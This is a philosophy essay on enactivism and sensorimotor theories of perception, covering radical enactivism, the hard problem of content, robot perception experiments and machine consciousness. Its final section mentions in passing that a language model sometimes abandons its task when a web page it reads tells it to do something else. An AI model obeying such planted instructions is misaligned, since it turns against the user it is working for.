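Enactivism is a family of views on which minds consist in what living beings do in their surroundings, not in inner models of them. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), where they described enaction as the bringing forth of a world. Thompson's *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* (2025) compares this idea with Noë's idea that we enact the world's presence to us. Hutto and Myin's radical enactivism differs from both mainly in denying that the most basic kinds of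 mind involve content.

A belief that there is milk in the fridge has content, because it is true if there is milk there and false if there isn't. Most cognitive scientists assume that perception has content too, so that someone who sees the milk is in a state that represents the fridge accurately or inaccurately. Hutto and Myin deny this, and their main argument starts from the notion of information.

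Scientists can legitimately say that one thing carries information about another when the two vary together. A tree's rings vary with its age, so a forester can use them to work out how old it is. But the rings are neither true nor false. If a tree grew two rings in one odd year, the forester might misjudge its age, but the mistake would be the forester's. In the same way, a brain state does not have content just because it varies with the presence of faces. Hutto and Myin think nobody has shown what turns covariation into content.

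The best-known proposals appeal to evolution. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, brains have the biological function of using such covariation, as hearts have the function of pumping blood. Hutto and Myin accept that brains have this function but deny that it produces anything true or false, since a brain could use a regularity without describing it. They call this the "hard problem of content", an allusion to David Chalmers's "hard problem" of consciousness. They say that until someone solves it, we should explain basic perception without content. Organisms are "set up to be set off by worldly offerings", meaning that evolution and their own past have shaped them to respond to particular things.

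One consequence of Hutto and Myin's view is that an illusory experience is neither right nor wrong. When a straight stick looks bent in water, people usually say that vision has got the stick wrong. Hutto and Myin place the error in the judgment that the stick is bent, which the experience may prompt.

Hutto and Myin's argument shifts the burden of proof to defenders of content, but it does not prove that no account of content could succeed. Silverman points out that much of science could carry on regardless, because researchers can define "content" as a certain kind of covariation or treat it as a useful fiction for predicting behaviour. Neither option helps philosophers like Michael Tye, who want to explain the look of red as the content of a brain state. If "content" is just another name for a type of brain state, the look of red is as puzzling as before, and if content is a fiction, it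 cannot be what someone experiences. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for theories of conscious experience than for theories of behaviour.

In *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, Mohan Matthen gives the strongest defence of content. He agrees that covariation is not content, but denies that we therefore need a richer kind of information. Suppose Sally believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off. We expect her to conclude that the match is off, but covariation between her beliefs and the facts would not guarantee this. She draws the conclusion because her beliefs belong to a system in which states affect each other in ways that follow the logic of the information they carry. Matthen thinks a state gets its content from belonging to such a system.

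Matthen finds the same arrangement in perception. Cells in one part of the brain respond to circles, lines and ovals, and a face area responds when these shapes form a face but not when they are scrambled. When sight and touch disagree about an object's shape, what a person perceives depends on both, and touch counts for more if the view is blurred. This is hard to describe without saying that the brain takes account of how reliable each sense is. Learning is another example. A dog that expects food at five will sit by its bowl, whine and slobber if none arrives, and a single stored association explains these responses better than a separate rewiring of each. Hutto and Myin had drawn support from Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s and 1990s, which steer around obstacles without a stored map, but he notes that those robots, unlike animals, did not learn.

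Hutto and Myin could reply that Matthen has described causes that happen to fit a logic, but hasn't shown that anything in the brain is true or false. That may be so, but if this arrangement of causes explains how an animal learns and combines its senses, it is not clear what truth or falsity would add to the explanation, or why a scientist should wait for it to be shown.

They do not claim that all thinking lacks content. Hutto and Myin (2017), in *Evolving Enactivism*, describe the human mind as "duplex", with contentless forms of cognition that interact with forms that have content. Content first appears with public symbols and the social practices of using them. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls its predecessor largely a polemic and notes that Hutto and Myin advertise this one as a positive account. (Myin and others have since argued on related grounds that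 computation depends on cognition, and not the other way round.)

This is fairly easy to see with words. If a child calls a lemon an orange, other speakers correct her, and their practice of correcting gives sense to the idea that she made a mistake. But Hutto and Myin then need to explain why correction by other people can create a standard of truth when the consequences of acting in the world cannot. A defender of content will say that a predator that pounces on a shadow and goes hungry also got something wrong.

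The duplex view also has to explain how the two kinds of cognition affect each other. A University of Antwerp project studying this uses the example of a lemon. Seeing a lemon leads a person to believe that one is in front of her, and knowing that a shape is a lemon can make it look yellower than another shape would. The usual explanation is that perception and belief exchange messages. This can't be right if perception has no content, so the project tries to explain such effects through the organism's attunement to regularities.

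### What happens to experience

Hutto and Myin write that basic perception is "phenomenally charged and intentionally directed", meaning that it feels like something and is directed at things in the world, even though it has no content. They keep the sensorimotor idea that what an experience is like depends on how the organism interacts with its surroundings, but they don't expect anyone to deduce the feel from a physical description of that interaction. In their view, the experience is the activity, and a physical description of that activity can be true but incomplete.

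Myin and Farid Zahnoun developed this into a theory in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory* (2018). In the 1950s, some philosophers proposed that sensations are identical with brain processes. Myin and Zahnoun instead identify experiences with interactions between an organism and its environment. If an experience and an interaction are the same thing, neither produces the other, so there is no need to explain how an interaction gives rise to an experience. Similarly, lightning is an electrical discharge in the sky, so we don't ask how the discharge gives rise to it.

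This removes the question of how experience is produced, but we still need a reason to accept the identity. People accept that lightning is a discharge because the discharge accounts for the flash, the thunder and the damage. Squeezing may account for the softness of a sponge about as well, but colour is again the harder case. Dreams are also a problem, because a sleeper who sees red is not interacting with anything red. In a conference abstract, Myin proposes that a pattern of interaction that unfolds as it has in the organism's past may be enough. One could extend this to dreams by saying that the dreamer partly re-enacts how she has looked at red things before. Her brain would then do most of the re-enacting, which brings the theory closer to the older identity theory than Myin would probably like.

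Noë, Myin's co-author in 2005, thinks radical enactivism sidesteps the most important question, which he identifies in *The enactive approach* (2021) as how the world comes to be present to us at all. He now suggests the name "sensorimotor knowledge enactivism" for his own view, because he thinks perceptual experience depends on the perceiver's knowledge of the sensorimotor laws, not merely on the fact that those laws hold. Hutto had recommended the opposite in 2005.

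Noë points out that animals use their senses to find hidden nuts and to spot predators. If an animal's experience does not present things as being a certain way, he does not see how the animal could be aware of the nuts or the predator. He compares such experiences to the "sense data" of earlier philosophers, private sensations that by themselves give us no information about the world. He also rejects the idea that a human mind is an animal mind with language added. A monkey and a person may look at the same book with similar visual systems, but only the person sees a book, because books have a place in her life.

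Hutto and Myin hold that no inner state represents the sunset, and infer that seeing the sunset has no content. Noë also calls this inference fallacious, since it works only if whatever we experience must be represented inside the head, which enactivists are supposed to deny. This criticism is only partly fair. The hard problem of content is to explain how anything in nature could be true or false, and it arises for a whole animal's experience as much as for its neurons.

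In *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, Hutto and Myin answered the charge that they deny the three things in the title and set out what they positively claim. Their 2013 book supports them, since it plainly affirms that perceivers experience the world. Noë is more convincing when he complains that they say much more about what basic perception lacks than about what it is. Matthen raises a similar problem with an example about wrestling. Someone who wrestles with the tallest man in Regina does so whether or not she knows how tall he is. Wrestling is an interaction with him, but seeing him seems to involve more, because he looks some particular way to her. Hutto and Myin need to explain that difference without saying that she represents him as being that way, and calling perception "intentionally directed" does not explain it.

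Myin has since written a textbook, *Of a Different Mind* (2026), which introduces standard analytical philosophy of mind alongside views on which action, not thought, is the most fundamental thing a mind does. The publisher describes its approach as pluralist, which suggests a milder tone than that of the 2013 book, which describes the defenders of content as an army in retreat.

O'Regan has not followed Myin into radical enactivism. According to Noë, O'Regan still holds in his 2011 book that perceivers explore the world by drawing on their knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies. In his exchange with Block, he said that the brain detects things and encodes its past, which Hutto and Myin would want to rephrase. He also opposes the idea of inner pictures, and he and Alexander Terekhov have argued that the brain does not represent space as a set of coordinates. But O'Regan can leave the question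 of what the brain represents to neuroscientists, because he claims only that representing something is not what makes it felt. He also still wants to explain feel through things that a scientist can measure, such as corporality, while Myin no longer thinks such an explanation is possible.

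## What would a machine need in order to perceive or be conscious?

O'Regan's approach bears directly on machines because engineers can often build what scientists can measure. It gives engineers fairly clear guidance on perception. A machine must be able to act and to pick up how its input changes when it does, but it needs no inner picture of its surroundings. In 2003 David Philipona, O'Regan and others began to test how much a machine could learn from such changes alone.

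### Working out that space has three dimensions

In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and J.-P. Nadal showed that a program controlling a body can deduce how many dimensions the surrounding space has, even without a description of that body. The program sends out one list of numbers and receives another, with nothing to indicate what the outgoing numbers move or which incoming ones come from an eye and which from an ear. Their method needed unrealistically precise measurements. In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues developed a more robust method and tested it on the simulated head of a rat.

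The method looks for movements that cancel out. If the rat's head shifts slightly to the left and everything around it shifts left by the same amount, the input stays the same. Philipona and colleagues write the input as *S* = φ(*M*, *E*), where *M* is the motor output and *E* is the state of the environment. A change *g*₁ in the motor output and a change *g*₂ in the environment cancel out if

φ(*g*₁(*M*), *g*₂(*E*)) = φ(*M*, *E*).

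Whether a movement of the surroundings can cancel the sensory effect of a head movement depends on the geometry of the world, not on how the sensors encode it. For instance, two light meters may give different readings near a lone lamp, but each gives the same reading everywhere at a given distance from it. In three-dimensional space, a rigid object can move in six independent ways, shifting along three axes and turning around three. So the program should find six independent head movements that a movement of the surroundings could cancel.

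The simulated head had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. The simulation mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 input numbers, and mixed 300 output numbers into 16 controls for the head and eyes. The environment consisted of nine small lights.

First the lights stayed still while the program varied its output. The input changed in 14 independent ways, two fewer than the number of controls, because for each eye the eyelids and the pupil both just alter how much light gets in. Then the program held its output constant while the lights moved, and the input changed in 27 independent ways, three for each light. If these two sets had nothing in common, they would add up to 41. Together they came to only 35, so the number of changes that belong to both sets is

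14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

Random commands made the head, gaze and eyelids move without coordination. When the program sent the commands for these six changes, the head moved as a rigid whole.

This result is striking because nothing in the 300 numbers was labelled as spatial. But the designers helped the program by telling it which numbers were inputs and which comparison to make, and by arranging for the lights to move while the head kept still. The program could not yet separate shifting from turning, and Philipona and colleagues named the discovery of objects as a later goal. *Discovering space* (2018), which O'Regan co-wrote, used the same idea of sensory changes that either the agent or its surroundings can produce to recover which positions are neighbours and how distances compare.

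Pak describes an algorithm by Doris Tsao and colleagues that picks out objects by what happens at their edges. When an observer moves, a near surface slides across a far one, and the flow of the image breaks where they meet. Tsao's group later found that humans, macaques and lemurs use these breaks to separate objects, while rats and tree shrews rely on texture. So a machine could perceive the same objects as we do without using the same laws.

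A machine might not need many laws either. Pak also recounts how Mandyam Srinivasan studied how bees steer through a hive's narrow opening. Srinivasan flew bees down a corridor with vertical markers on its walls and changed their spacing while keeping the overall contrast constant. The bees still changed course, which suggests that they steer by how the edges expand as they approach, not by balancing the contrast on the two sides.

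### Measuring the laws in a walking robot

A simulated world contains only the physics its programmers put in. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, describe experiments with a real four-legged robot called Puppy. It has a motor in each hip, sensors for the angles of its hips and knees, and a pressure sensor in each foot.

The experimenters wanted to know how strongly each motor affects each sensor, so they used a measure called transfer entropy. It indicates how much better one can predict the next value of signal *B* if one knows the present value of signal *A* as well as that of *B*:

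*T* = *H*(next *B* | present *B*) − *H*(next *B* | present *B* and present *A*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. When Puppy moved its legs at random, each motor had its strongest effect on the angle of its own hip and weaker effects on the knee and foot of the same leg. Someone who saw only these numbers could have worked out roughly how the body fits together.

When Puppy ran with a regular gait, the flows of information grew larger, and their pattern differed from gait to gait. The pattern also depended on the ground, though less than on the gait. With one gait, running on plastic foil produced a clear flow from the motors to the left foot. On Styrofoam or rubber, that flow disappeared and the left knee responded more, because the robot's posture changed and its foot landed at a different angle.

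A robot has trouble recognising what it is running on because most of the variation in its sensor input comes from its own movements. The experimenters found that a program classified the ground significantly worse from the sensors alone than when it also took the gait into account. Classification improved further when the program used data from a longer stretch of running.

O'Regan and Noë's theory predicts this, because it holds that input reveals little about an object unless the perceiver takes account of what she is doing. But a less ambitious theory also predicts it, since any extra information about what affects a signal tends to help with classifying it. Someone who believes in inner representations can say that the gait helps the robot build a better one. The experiment is good evidence about what a perceiving machine should keep track of, but it doesn't settle whether perceiving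 consists in keeping track of it.

### O'Regan's robot that feels

The robot Puppy can tell foil from rubber, but few people would say that it feels the rubber. In 2005 O'Regan and colleagues saw no logical obstacle to building conscious access into a machine, and if sensations are skills, robots can have them too. It seems to follow that an engineer could build a robot with both conscious access and sensations.

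O'Regan drew this conclusion in a 2010 talk. According to *How to Make a Robot that Feels* (Arrabales and O'Regan, 2010), the robot would need a notion of itself in addition to its skills, and this self must have access to the fact that the robot is currently exercising the skill that goes with, say, red. O'Regan thinks computational processes could provide both, so a robot with enough of them should be phenomenally conscious.

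The robot would not have to be doing anything while it felt something, just like the Porsche driver who takes her hands off the wheel. O'Regan thinks that even a completely paralyzed patient can have sensations, provided that her movements once changed her sensory input and she takes the same changes to be possible now. By this reasoning, a robot bolted to the floor after years of moving about could go on feeling. A machine that had never moved presumably could not, unless its makers gave it the traces that such a past would have left.

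Soon after O'Regan's 2011 book came out, an interviewer for the Convergent Science Network podcast asked him whether the robot in the Terminator films would feel pain when it ends up in a boiling vat. O'Regan said it would, because a robot that behaves in the way we call having a feel has one, and nobody needs to build in anything more. The interviewer objected that this risks being true by definition. O'Regan agreed and called it a "scientific trick" like the redefinition of life.

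A definition can be useful, but nobody is obliged to accept it. Agreeing to call the Terminator's behaviour "feeling" does not settle whether it would be cruel to lower it into the vat.

The definition may also be too broad, a worry Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio raised in a 2001 commentary on O'Regan and Noë's founding paper. A simple robot that plays table tennis exploits the laws that link its movements to its input, and it uses what it detects to plan its next shot. It seems to meet the conditions for visual experience, yet hardly anyone would say it has any.

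O'Regan responds to cases like this in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*. He accepts that thermostats, missile guidance systems and the human digestive system engage in sensorimotor interactions, but says that they surely feel nothing. He argues that greater complexity or an ability to learn can't explain the difference, because economies are complex and adaptable too, and nobody can say why a particular amount of either should bring feeling with it. Adding a special system for emotion or arousal would only raise the old question of how that system produces a feel.

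O'Regan concludes that a machine would also need higher-order access to be conscious, which his absent-minded driver lacks. He illustrates this with a dishwashing robot that detects that sponges are soft and plates are hard, so it wipes the plates with the sponge. The robot uses the softness, but people would not normally call it conscious of the softness. They still wouldn't if it printed a message saying it was checking for softness, because the dishwashing routine could produce that message automatically.

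The robot would have to know what it was doing in a wider context. It could attend instead to the heat of the water, the television in the background or the tiredness in its limbs. It might notice that there are more dishes than usual, or that reading a book would be more pleasant. O'Regan thinks that being conscious of the softness includes knowing that one could attend to these things, even while they stay at the fringe of awareness.

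This does not yet explain the difference between feeling the softness and merely knowing about it. O'Regan replies that the fringe also includes facts about the contact itself. The input changes when the fingers move, an insect inside the sponge could brush against them, and a hidden pin could grab the robot's attention. He claims that phenomenal consciousness consists only of potential access to facts like these, together with the partial loss of control over one's thoughts that a pin can cause.

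Requiring higher-order access excludes the thermostat, and probably the table-tennis robot. It also has a consequence that O'Regan calls uncomfortable. Babies and many animals have less higher-order access than adults do, so they must be less conscious of pain, if they are conscious of it at all. A sufficiently reflective dishwashing robot might then be more conscious than a frog. O'Regan responds that we should look elsewhere for reasons to give babies anaesthetics. But he defends the need for higher-order access by appealing to what people normally mean by "conscious", and people normally think that a screaming newborn feels pain.

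Some of the items in the robot's fringe are also harder to supply than they look. A robot can be aware of tired limbs only if its limbs can tire. Hoffmann and Pfeifer point out that Erica, a robot that closely resembles a woman, has no sensors for pain and no parts that get sore from overuse. If Erica said she was tired, the statement would be false.

Sensorimotor ideas have also entered the wider debate about conscious AI, in a weaker form. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. One indicator, embodiment, is that a system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. The transfer entropy figures alone would not qualify Puppy, because the experimenters calculated them and the robot did not use them. The emphasis on sensorimotor laws remains from O'Regan and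 Noë, but a model of those laws is only one piece of evidence among many.

### What radical enactivism would deny to a computer

O'Regan assumes that computation could give a robot a self and access to its own activity. Hutto and Myin would reject that assumption, because they argued in 2018, with Anco Peeters and Farid Zahnoun, that computation depends on cognition and so cannot be its basis.

The hard problem of content helps explain this. The voltages in a chip vary with other things, as tree rings do, but this does not make them stand for anything. Engineers can treat one voltage as a 1 and another as a 0 because they already share a practice of using symbols. If computing means handling symbols that stand for something, minds must exist before computation can.

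If this is right, running a particular program can never make a machine perceive, but a machine might still perceive for other reasons. Hutto and Myin locate basic perception in the way an organism engages with its surroundings, and a robot can do that too, whatever chips it has inside. The argument about computation does not settle whether design and training could do for a robot what evolution and individual history do for an organism.

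The argument depends on what computing is. Some philosophers think that a device computes if its physical states change according to a suitable rule, whether or not the states stand for anything. On that view, a chip would go on computing even if everyone who could interpret it had died, and Hutto and Myin would need a different reason to put cognition first.

Radical enactivists also face a problem that O'Regan's extra condition was meant to avoid. O'Regan notes that they recommend dropping cognitive access and keeping only the sensorimotor interactions. He doesn't mind if they describe access without representations, but he thinks some form of it has to stay, because otherwise nothing stops us from attributing experience to mice and then to missiles. Radical enactivists can reply that only certain interactions are experiences, but they would then have to explain what a mouse's scurrying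 has that the robot Puppy's trotting lacks.

### Three machines compared

O'Regan, Myin and Noë meant corporality and alerting capacity to be measurable in any signal, so both can be applied to machines. The placements below use their 2005 definitions but are not their own judgments.

An image classifier receives a photograph and returns a label such as "sponge". It has no body to move, so its input has no corporality. The input has no alerting capacity either, because the program does nothing between photographs that a sudden change could interrupt. On the sensorimotor account, the input is therefore not sensory, however accurate the labels are.

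A robot that drives around with a camera does much better. Its camera signal has high corporality because every turn of the wheels shifts the image. The signal's alerting capacity depends on how the robot responds when something suddenly moves in front of it. If a reflex stops the wheels but the planning software carries on, the signal has no more alerting capacity than our sense of balance has, according to the 2005 papers. If the movement also makes the robot drop its current plan and respond to the moving object, the signal has the kind of alerting capacity that sights and sounds have for us.

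A language model that works through software tools is harder to classify. It can open a file, run code and read the result, so what it receives depends on what it does. But corporality concerns movements of a body, and most of these results arrive only because the model requested them, which makes them more like things one looks up in memory than things one sees. Tool results also usually arrive when the model is waiting for them, so they don't interrupt it. However, a model sometimes abandons its task because a web page it is reading contains an instruction to do something else. The input then takes control, but through the meaning of the words rather than a sudden change in the signal.

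Low scores on the two properties would not show that the language model is unconscious, because those properties concern only how sensory a state is. Consciousness depends on higher-order access, and O'Regan's dishwashing robot is less help in testing for that than it was in 2014. He wanted evidence that the robot knew what it was doing in a wider context. A language model can easily write that the water is hot, that there are more dishes than usual and that it would rather be reading, because people have written such things many times. An experimenter would have to find out whether the robot's words depend on anything in its situation, for example by cooling the water unannounced and checking whether its remarks and plans both change.
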